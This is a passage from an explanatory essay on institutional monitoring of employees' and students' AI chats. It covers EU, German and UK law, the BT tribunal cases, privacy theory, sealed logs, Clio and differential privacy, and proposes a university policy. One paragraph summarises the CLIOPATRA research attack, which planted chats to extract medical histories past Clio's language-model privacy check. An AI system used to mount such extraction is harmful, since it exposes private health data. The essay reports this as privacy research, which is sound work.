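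An employer could therefore break the Act by inferring stress from a nurse's typing speed, but probably not by inferring it from the words typed. This is odd, because the words usually reveal more. California's new law on emotional surveillance at work may go further than the European ban here.

The Act also classifies some uses of AI as "high-risk" and imposes duties on them, such as human oversight. At work, these uses include systems that monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour. A filter that only blocks card numbers might fall outside this category, but a tool that gives each employee a risk score is much more likely to fall within it. In education, the list includes software that detects forbidden behaviour during tests. It doesn't clearly include software that searches pupils' ordinary chats for signs of self-harm, even though a mistake there could do more damage than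 a wrong accusation of cheating.

Before an employer uses a high-risk system at work, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. This duty doesn't require the employer to get their agreement.

These high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for systems used in employment and education to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Many systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so an employer that buys monitoring software early may avoid the new duties for years. The GDPR's duty to inform people applies in the meantime.

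The Omnibus kept the ban on inferring emotions. It also added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, but these do not concern prompt logs. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, describes them as covering AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

### The works council's veto in Germany

German employees can have much more influence over monitoring than the AI Act gives them. In many private companies they elect a works council, which must agree before the employer introduces technology designed to monitor behaviour or performance. Courts apply this requirement to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the council and employer can't agree, a conciliation committee with an independent chair decides. A works council could therefore insist that a company delete prompts after a week, or that no analyst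 open one without a council member present.

A works council's power depends on what the employer can see. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through personal accounts. The company received no information about who used the tool or what they typed, so it wasn't monitoring anyone. The result would probably have been different if the company had provided managed accounts with a searchable log.

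An agreement with a works council doesn't make unnecessary monitoring lawful. In December 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about a German company that had loaded employees' real data into new personnel software while testing it. The court held that agreements between employers and works councils must comply with the GDPR's general rules, including the test of necessity, and that judges can fully review whether they do.

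### Britain's guidance and its three options

The EU AI Act isn't part of British law, so British employees depend mostly on data protection, employment and human rights law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The ICO advises employers to choose the least intrusive method, explain the monitoring to staff and avoid relying on consent in most cases. Secret monitoring is justifiable only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime. The ICO also notes that people expect more privacy at home, which matters when someone uses a managed account there.

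The UK government consulted from July to September 2026 on whether these rules were enough. Its consultation paper covers digital tools that collect or analyse information about workers, including their communications, so it would cover scanning prompts. It says employers don't always understand the existing law or apply it consistently. According to the paper, one in three organisations actively monitored employees' digital activity in 2025, up from one in five in 2023. That growth is uncertain because the 2025 figure comes from a survey of managers, while the 2023 figure comes from asking the public whether an employer had monitored them. Other estimates in the paper range from 20 to 85 per cent.

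The paper sets out eight principles, including a clear purpose, engagement with workers, human oversight and regular review. It also offers three ways to promote them.

| Option | What employers would have to do | If they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| A. Statutory code of practice, with guidance | Follow the code, or risk having a tribunal take the failure into account | A worker who won another claim, such as unfair dismissal, could receive up to 25% more compensation |
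| B. Duty to consult and negotiate | Seek agreement with a union or elected representatives before introducing monitoring | A tribunal could penalise the failure to consult, but probably not stop the monitoring |
| C. Guidance only | Nothing new | Nothing new |

The government stated no preference and said it might decide not to intervene. Option B would give workers the most influence, but still much less than a German works council has, because the employer could go ahead without an agreement. It would also be hard to apply to AI tools, because providers add monitoring features in ordinary software updates, and the law would have to say which updates were significant enough to require new talks.

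Under option A, nobody could sue an employer merely for ignoring the code. If an employee learned that managers had been reading their prompts, but still had their job and hadn't suffered discrimination, the code would probably not help them at a tribunal.

### The British Telecommunications cases

British tribunals can examine how an employer uses messages it has searched. In *Khokhar and Miller v British Telecommunications*, BT dismissed two call-centre workers over a conversation on Microsoft Teams. According to PJH Law's *In Khokhar & Miller v British Telecommunications Plc*, a colleague had written angrily about another colleague in words that, taken literally, implied violence, and the two had replied in support. BT treated this as inciting violence. The tribunal found both dismissals unfair and held that BT should have investigated more widely and considered lesser penalties. Excello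 Law's *When is an employer justified in dismissing an employee?* adds that the tribunal criticised BT for ignoring context and workplace culture. Vioque (2026) reports in *BT To Pay £58K To Staff Members Fired Over Chat Remarks* that BT had to pay the two workers a total of £57,948.

Another judgment, the Employment Tribunals (Scotland)'s *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc*, describes in detail the search that probably led to the dismissals. In January 2025 somebody reported misuse of Teams at BT's contact centre in Dundee. BT's investigators searched messages from 1 October 2024 to 9 January 2025 for any language that looked worrying. BT then dismissed 12 people.

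Jack Caird was one of them. The search found that he had called a colleague an "Arab bastard". The colleague supported Dundee United, whose fans are known as Arabs, and Caird supported Dundee. The manager who dismissed him accepted this explanation, but the manager who heard his appeal held the phrase against him again.

Caird had also posted a screenshot about Islamophobia Awareness Month and commented that it was what the nation needed right now. He said he was questioning the length of the campaign. His previous message, "a full month", was in the investigators' report, but neither manager seems to have taken it into account. They also blamed him for other people's offensive replies. His line manager had recommended treating the case as gross misconduct without asking him any questions.

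The tribunal found the dismissal unfair and awarded Caird £10,926. This included £814 from a 10 per cent increase to part of the award, because BT had ignored the existing code on disciplinary procedures. The maximum increase, 25 per cent, would have been about £2,035. If option A's code on monitoring carried the same penalty, the amount would be negligible for a company of BT's size.

Caird claimed only unfair dismissal, so the tribunal didn't decide whether BT was entitled to search three months of messages after one report. A search that intrudes on privacy doesn't automatically make a dismissal unfair. In *J Alom v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), the Employment Appeal Tribunal found that a search of an employee's work computer didn't make his dismissal unfair, because the employer hadn't relied on the results.

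These cases concern messages between colleagues, which can frighten or insult the people who read them. A prompt goes only to software, so an employer would usually have less reason to punish someone for its tone. But an investigator could misread a prompt more easily. Caird could call on a colleague who knew the football nickname, and BT's appeal manager interviewed him. An employee who had asked an AI tool to make an angry email sound calmer might have no such witness, and a search for worrying language would find the angry draft first.

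## What institutions owe the people they monitor

The tribunal in Jack Caird's case did not have to decide whether BT should have searched three months of messages. Many such searches are lawful, especially in the United States, where a short notice often defeats an employee's claim to privacy. But an institution can obey the law and still treat people badly, so it has to decide what it owes them beyond the legal minimum.

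### The case for monitoring

The argument for monitoring runs as follows:

1. The institution supplies the AI tool and answers for harm that people do with it.
2. Some misuse is serious.
3. Logs help staff to detect it.
4. The institution tells users about the logs.
5. Therefore, the institution may log conversations and classify them.

The argument that institutions may monitor users because they are responsible for how their tools are used is strongest for data leaks. If a nurse's prompts expose patients' histories, the hospital has to answer to patients and regulators. The argument is weaker for cheating, which mostly harms the student who cheats. Responsibility also doesn't justify every precaution. A landlord is responsible for fire safety but may not put cameras in tenants' bedrooms. Supporters of monitoring can reply that a tenant rents a private space, while an employee borrows a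 tool for a job. That reply is fair for an accountant's spreadsheets, but less fair for a school that gives teenagers a chatbot and encourages them to ask it anything.

An institution can justify monitoring people only if the misuse it actually looks for is serious. Fear of a school shooting, for example, can't justify software that mostly catches pupils asking for help with homework.

Logs aren't always necessary for detection, since software can block a card number without keeping the prompt. The best reason to store logs is that some attacks show up only across many conversations, which may come from several accounts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). This justifies a security team keeping recent logs for a few weeks, but not searching them for unhappy employees.

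People can be told about monitoring without agreeing to it. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2011) argues that notice and consent depend on the mistaken assumption that people can understand everything relevant to their choice when they make it. A student who needs the tool for coursework has little choice anyway. Notice is still useful, because someone who knows that the university keeps prompts can take a personal question elsewhere.

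Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they give the institution a reason to log conversations but there could be a stronger reason not to. The argument also needs the premises that monitoring prevents more harm than it causes and that no less revealing method would work nearly as well. Both are plausible for a filter that blocks card numbers, but much less plausible for a searchable archive of everything staff have typed.

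### The case against routine reading

Opponents of routine reading can argue:

1. People think aloud in AI tools.
2. Watching them suppresses some lawful thought.
3. The watcher has power over their grades, care or pay.
4. Therefore, the institution needs a specific justification before anyone reads what they wrote.

Song and colleagues, who studied shared accounts in South Korea, call AI chats "cognitive traces" because they preserve questions, tentative reasoning and emotions, whereas a Netflix history shows only what somebody watched. Most prompts at work are probably dull, as supporters of monitoring can point out, but a reviewer can't tell which ones are without reading them.

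Monitoring probably discourages some lawful thought, but the average effects in experiments are small, and nobody seems to have tested how a monitoring notice on an institution's AI tool affects users. If the loss is small, a moderate benefit could outweigh it. Opponents of monitoring can reply that the loss falls mainly on people with sensitive questions, who may get nothing in return.

The premise about power still seems to apply to an IT analyst, who rarely decides anyone's grade or pay but can pass a chat to somebody who does. The user has no way of knowing whether that will happen. An institution that reliably kept chats away from managers and teachers could answer this argument better than one that only promised discretion.

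The two conclusions are compatible, because an institution could let software classify every conversation and still forbid staff to read one without a specific reason. The disagreement is over whether a classifier's flag is a good enough reason, and that should depend on what is at stake and who will read the conversation. Most flags for suicide will be wrong, but having a counsellor read a harmless chat does far less damage than missing a real plan. A flag for cheating is a poor reason to open a chat, because the teacher can ask the student to explain the essay instead.

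### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why it matters who reads a chat and for what purpose. Nissenbaum (2004) argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. Some norms govern what is appropriate to reveal there, and others govern where the information may go next. Zimmer (2005) gives the example in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* of a doctor who may tell colleagues a patient's symptoms or family history to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name. Nissenbaum (2007) points to the confidentiality rules of lawyers and doctors as evidence that such norms already exist.

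Suppose the payroll officer's university scans prompts for leaks, and a security analyst opens her letter about medical treatment because it contains a staff number. She included her diagnosis to get help writing the letter, and the analyst may see it only to check whether payroll data is leaking. If the analyst tells her manager about the diagnosis and the manager considers it at her appraisal, the information has reached a new recipient and is being used for a new purpose. Her manager had no right to demand the draft, and the scanner flagging it doesn't change that. For the same reason, the university shouldn't use the letter to discipline her for writing personal prompts at work.

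Nissenbaum builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice", in which an advantage in one part of life shouldn't bring power in another. Wealth shouldn't buy a court verdict, for example. Nissenbaum calls public surveillance that breaks these norms a kind of tyranny. Tyranny is a strong word for a line manager reviewing usage data, but the worry is similar, because authority to protect a network can become authority over somebody's career.

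Anthropic sets limits on how employers may use its smart reports, which show what a team does with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, Claude reads a sample of the team's transcripts and groups them by type of work. The reports hide names by default and log each time a viewer reveals them. Employers can't ask about health, union activity, whistleblowing or feelings about a named person, and the reports don't summarize sessions on these subjects. Anthropic also tells employers not to use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions.

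That last rule depends on managers obeying it. Owners can let team leads run reports on their own groups, according to Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026). For ordinary work, a lead can open a list of sessions showing the date, cost and a one-paragraph summary of each. In a team of five, the lead will often know who wrote Tuesday's budget analysis, even without a name, and may remember it at appraisal time.

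One objection to contextual integrity is that AI tools are too new to have settled norms, so an employer could set a norm by announcing that chats count towards appraisals. Defenders of the theory answer that a new practice must also serve the purpose of the setting and wider values such as fairness. Judging people on the rough drafts in their chats would probably drive them to draft elsewhere, harming both the work and their privacy.

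It would also be absurd for an analyst looking for a data leak to ignore a credible plan to kill someone. An institution can announce an exception for threats to life in advance, but an exception for "anything of concern" would make the rule meaningless.

### Before monitoring starts

These arguments support nine duties, four of which apply before the software is switched on. An institution owes people a plain notice, because they can't decide what to type without knowing who might read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service deserves to know where the company stores it, for how long, and what it will do with it. An institution should also tell people who can read their chats, on what grounds, and what may happen as a result. CU Boulder's list of every metadata field is a good model, although the heading above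 its 90-day retention limit refers to Wi-Fi data, apparently left over from another notice. Keeping a notice accurate takes work whenever the provider adds a feature. Administrators who object that detail helps people evade detection can leave out the trigger words.

The purpose in the notice should be narrow enough to rule out some searches. "Security and compliance" would cover almost any search, whereas "stopping payroll records from leaving the university" wouldn't cover a search for complaints about the vice-chancellor. With a narrow purpose, the institution gives up information it might like to have, such as who is looking for another job. If a threat arises that administrators didn't foresee, they can add a purpose and apply it only to chats written after they announce it.

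The institution should choose the effective method that reveals the least to its staff, because a curious colleague can browse any readable copy and a thief can steal it. This may slow investigations, and the institution may have to pay for extra software. It shouldn't keep every chat readable just because investigators can't know in advance which one will matter, since the same reasoning would justify recording every conversation in the corridor.

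Limited retention protects people from uses that nobody has thought of yet, but it can also hurt innocent people, who can't use a deleted chat to clear themselves. Caird's earlier message, "a full month", supported his explanation of what he meant. When staff pursue a flag, they should keep enough of the surrounding conversation to show its context and let the rest expire. Anthropic chose 30 days for its most capable models, so the time it takes to notice slow attacks, which security teams may cite, hardly seems to justify a year.

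### When somebody wants to read a chat

Only a few trained people should be able to open chats, and the system should log each time they do. In the South Korean study, most interviewees had read other people's chats, often without leaving a trace. Song and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people spied on a partner less when the partner would know about it. An institution should therefore normally tell users when someone has read their chat, once doing so would no longer endanger anyone or spoil an investigation. Some users will be upset, and staff will have to spend time answering them. Somebody must also check the access log, and may have to read the same chats to judge whether a colleague had a good reason to open them. Checking only a small sample would limit this extra reading.

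A person should review a flag before it has consequences for the user. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Review takes money and staff, and when a provider sends its alerts to the customer, "the alert queue is now yours to staff" (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). The main objection to review is that a stranger has to read harmless chats. Institutions can avoid this by skipping review when a flag has no consequences for the user, for example when software has only blocked a card number.

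Nobody should receive a penalty without seeing the text and having a chance to explain it. BT's investigators could not have known from the words alone that "Arab" was a football nickname. A hearing takes time and may help a dishonest person prepare a story. In an emergency, the university may need to send someone to a student's room at once to protect the student, but any penalty can wait until after a hearing.

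If monitoring makes a nurse too nervous to ask the hospital's AI tool about depression, the hospital should offer a confidential alternative. This could be a counselling line, a doctor outside the management chain or an AI tool whose chats the hospital can't open. The alternative costs money, and people who plan harm could use it too, although they can already use unmonitored tools on their own phones. The case for an unmonitored chatbot is weaker for young children, for whom a trusted adult is probably safer.

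An institution should also publish its error rates for each category, how many chats staff opened and what happened afterwards. Otherwise nobody outside can judge whether the monitoring is proportionate. Reviewers can easily count false alarms as they work. To count missed cases, they would have to read a sample of unflagged chats, which the institution should avoid. It could instead test the software on invented chats or ones donated by volunteers, though the results would be less reliable. Small numbers can also identify people. If a report mentions one hospitalisation in the music department, everyone there may know who it was, so the institution should combine departments or years.

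### Would secrecy be kinder?

Nobody knows whether a precise notice makes people more or less wary of an AI tool. If it makes them more wary, an institution may be tempted to monitor in secret, because people can't be frightened by monitoring they don't know about. It could then catch the same misuse without discouraging the nurse.

Secrecy probably wouldn't last, though, because the first disciplinary hearing would reveal the monitoring. Staff would then have good reason to distrust every other tool. The institution would also lose the kind of deterrence the hospital achieved by emailing staff who had snooped.

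Even if the monitoring stayed secret, the nurse would be confiding in a reader they might have refused, and would have no reason to look for the confidential alternative or challenge a mistake. If an honest notice would drive away many lawful users, that is evidence against the monitoring, whether or not the institution discloses it.

A secret investigation of one person is easier to defend than secret monitoring of everyone. If a university has evidence that an employee is selling student records, a warning would let the employee destroy the remaining evidence. The university could justify a covert search if the search has a time limit, someone outside the department approves it, and the university discloses it afterwards. The university can explain in its general notice that such searches sometimes happen.

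### Ways to see less

The simplest way for an institution to limit what it sees is to keep only metadata, which can be enough to spot a stolen account. OpenAI says its Compliance API returns raw system data, while its workspace analytics give a cleaned version, so a university that only wants to know how many people use ChatGPT doesn't need the API. But metadata rarely reveals a threat to life, and it can still expose what someone is working on, as the project names at Oxford did. Reporting only department totals removes most of that risk.

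Software can also check a prompt, block it if necessary and raise an alert that keeps only the category and the time, not the text. The privacy panel that Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested on students checked messages in the user's browser before they were sent. A university could block bank details in the same way without holding the prompt. But if the record shows only "harassment, 14:05" and the text is gone, nobody can show that the label is wrong, so the user should be able to keep a copy of the prompt.

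Anthropic and OpenAI have designed similar systems to keep their own staff from reading customers' chats. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, customers can store logs in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for patterns over a rolling period and send alerts straight to the customer. Under OpenAI's version, the customer sees the full alert and can share the content with OpenAI to appeal. A bank using these systems can keep its secrets from the AI company, but the systems don't protect employees from the bank, which has the logs, the keys and the alerts.

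A sealed log would protect users better, because opening it takes two people. The software encrypts each conversation with its own key and splits that key in two. If the key were 7,294, for example, the security office would hold a random number, 5,108, and the university's privacy officer would hold the difference, 2,186. Real keys are much longer, and the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so neither half alone reveals anything about the key.

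To read a chat, the security office names the conversation and gives its reason. If the privacy officer agrees and supplies the other half of the decryption key, the system opens only that conversation and logs the request. When the retention period ends, the university destroys both halves of the key, which makes every copy unreadable, including the backups.

Sealing has weaknesses. The two people could collude, or the privacy officer could approve every request without thinking. Any classifier has to read the text before it is sealed, so sealing limits what staff can read more than what software can. The university may also lose useful features. Smart reports, for example, don't work for organisations that manage their own encryption keys.

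### How Clio summarises conversations

When an institution wants to know about its users as a group, it may need only an aggregate summary. The best-documented system for producing these is Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in stages:

1. A language model notes the topic of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software records simpler facts, such as the number of turns.
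2. Another model converts each topic into a list of numbers, so that similar topics get similar numbers, and an algorithm groups them.
3. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A language model reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes groups that still contain private information.
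6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from "writing assistance" down to help with a dark comedy.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew. It assigned 94 per cent to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. They also audited 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in Clio's final groups. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which a university could easily afford.

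Summaries are harder to check than conversations. In a 2026 trial, three outside research teams used the system to study how people use Claude. They saw only categories and percentages, and Anthropic's staff reviewed every category by hand before sharing it. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

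Clio's privacy protections can also be turned off. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. They found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam this way, although no single conversation had broken the rules. An institution with a similar system could switch from studying its users to investigating them by changing a few settings.

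A determined attacker may still get past the protections. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting chats in the data. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65 per cent of the invented patient chats they targeted. The automated privacy check failed to catch major leaks. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring further safeguards. An audit by Imperial College London did not identify any users in the data from the trial, but Annamalai and colleagues say that it didn't consider this kind of attacker. At a university, anyone with an account could plant chats, so publishing detailed summaries would be unwise.

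### What differential privacy adds

Clio depends on language models following an instruction to leave out private details. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on what a report can reveal about any one conversation. Let *x* and *x′* be two collections of chats that are identical except that one contains an extra chat. Let *M* be the program that writes the report, and *E* any set of possible reports. The program is differentially private if, for every such pair and every *E*,

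Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + *δ*.

One chat can't change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^*ε*, apart from a tiny allowance, *δ*. If *ε* is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so a reader could learn almost nothing about whether the payroll officer's letter was in the data. If *ε* is 5, the factor is about 148.

In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system like Clio with this guarantee. The system adds random noise when grouping the chats, measuring each group's size and counting keywords. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200. Another model then writes the group's summary from only the most common keywords, so it would have no private details to repeat even if it ignored its instructions.

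The protection makes the summaries much less informative. At the loosest setting, the system captured 72 per cent of the topics that a version without the guarantee found. At the strictest, it captured 8 per cent, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even that setting is fairly loose, because its *ε* values add up to 5, including the one for building the keyword list. That total is a worst-case limit on leakage, and the actual leakage may be far smaller. The guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so somebody with 200 conversations in the data has much weaker protection.

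### Why aggregates can't find the person in danger

Suppose a student tells the university's AI tool that she plans to kill herself tonight. Clio would probably either discard her chat, because too few other people had written anything similar, or put it in a large group with a title such as "coping with exam stress". A differentially private report could not lead anyone to her, however well it was engineered, because differential privacy guarantees that the report will be almost the same whether or not she wrote the message.

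Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't pick out an individual extreme case. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002 per cent of 250,000 conversations contained requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. That would be about five conversations, but the aggregate figure doesn't reveal who wrote them. A university could use a similar figure for distress to decide how many counsellors to hire. To find a particular student in distress, it would need software that examines individual chats and someone who can find out the student's name.

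### A policy for 30,000 users

Suppose a university gives 30,000 students and staff managed accounts. It keeps prompts in a sealed log for 30 days, and opening a chat requires both the security office and the privacy officer. Teachers and managers have no access, and nobody may use chats for appraisal. Usage statistics cover only groups of at least 50 people. The university explains all this in a one-page notice and warns users that the provider keeps its own copy under different rules.

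| | Data leaks | Cheating | Threats to life |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software looks for | Bank details and lists of student records | Nothing | Explicit statements about suicide or violence |
| First response | Block the prompt and explain why | The teacher discusses the work with the student | A counsellor reads the chat without seeing the name |
| When staff may open the log | When there is evidence that data has escaped | Never, though students may offer their own chats | When a counsellor needs more context to judge a danger |
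| Possible penalty | Yes, after a hearing | Yes, on other evidence and after a hearing | None for self-harm; for threats to others, only after a hearing |

Most leaks come from carelessness, so a user who has three prompts blocked in a month gets a private email and an offer of training. Staff open chats only if, for example, a list of students turns up online, and then only the chats of people who had access to that list.

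The university doesn't scan for cheating, because the same request can be cheating in one course and encouraged in another. Some lecturers will object, because they could sometimes use the log to prove a suspicion. But a determined cheat can use another tool, and scanning might discourage honest students from asking the basic questions they most need to ask.

Threats to life are the hardest case. In a hypothetical institution, users have 300,000 conversations a week, 30 of which reveal real danger, and a counsellor takes five minutes to read each flagged conversation. The table compares three possible classifier settings, with invented error rates.

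| Setting | Real cases caught each week | Harmless chats read each week | Counsellors' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad (catches 90%, wrongly flags 2%) | 27 | 6,000 | 502 |
| Medium (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 18 | 600 | 52 |
| Narrow (catches 30%, wrongly flags 0.02%) | 9 | 60 | 6 |

The medium setting finds nine more people a week than the narrow one, and counsellors read 60 more harmless chats for each of them. The broad setting finds another nine, but counsellors read 600 more harmless chats for each. The medium setting seems the most defensible. Counsellors would still read 18,000 harmless chats over 30 teaching weeks, and the notice should include this figure.

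If a counsellor thinks a flag is wrong, they dismiss it without learning the student's name. If they are worried, a second counsellor must agree before the system reveals who the student is. When the danger is immediate, one counsellor can act alone, and a colleague reviews the decision the next day. The counsellor tries to speak to the student first, and calls the police only if someone is in immediate danger and nobody else can help in time. Credible threats to other people also go to a small team trained to assess the risk of violence.

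Some adult students will say that their despair is none of the university's business. A university could respect that by having the AI tool offer a crisis line instead of scanning chats for self-harm. This would avoid reading harmless chats, but the university would miss students at risk who ignored the offer. The choice should depend partly on whether a counsellor is on duty overnight and at weekends, because a flag that nobody reads until Monday intrudes on the student's privacy without protecting them.

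Whichever it chooses, the university pays an outside charity to run a confidential advice line and learns only how many people use it. Each year it publishes how many chats its staff opened, how many flags were wrong and how many people received penalties.

Under this policy, the payroll officer's letter would pass the leak check because it contains no bank details or student records. The university would count it in her department's total and keep it for 30 days in the sealed log, where her manager couldn't search for it. But if she sued the university over her request for shorter hours, a legal hold could preserve the letter past the 30 days, and a court might order the university to open it.
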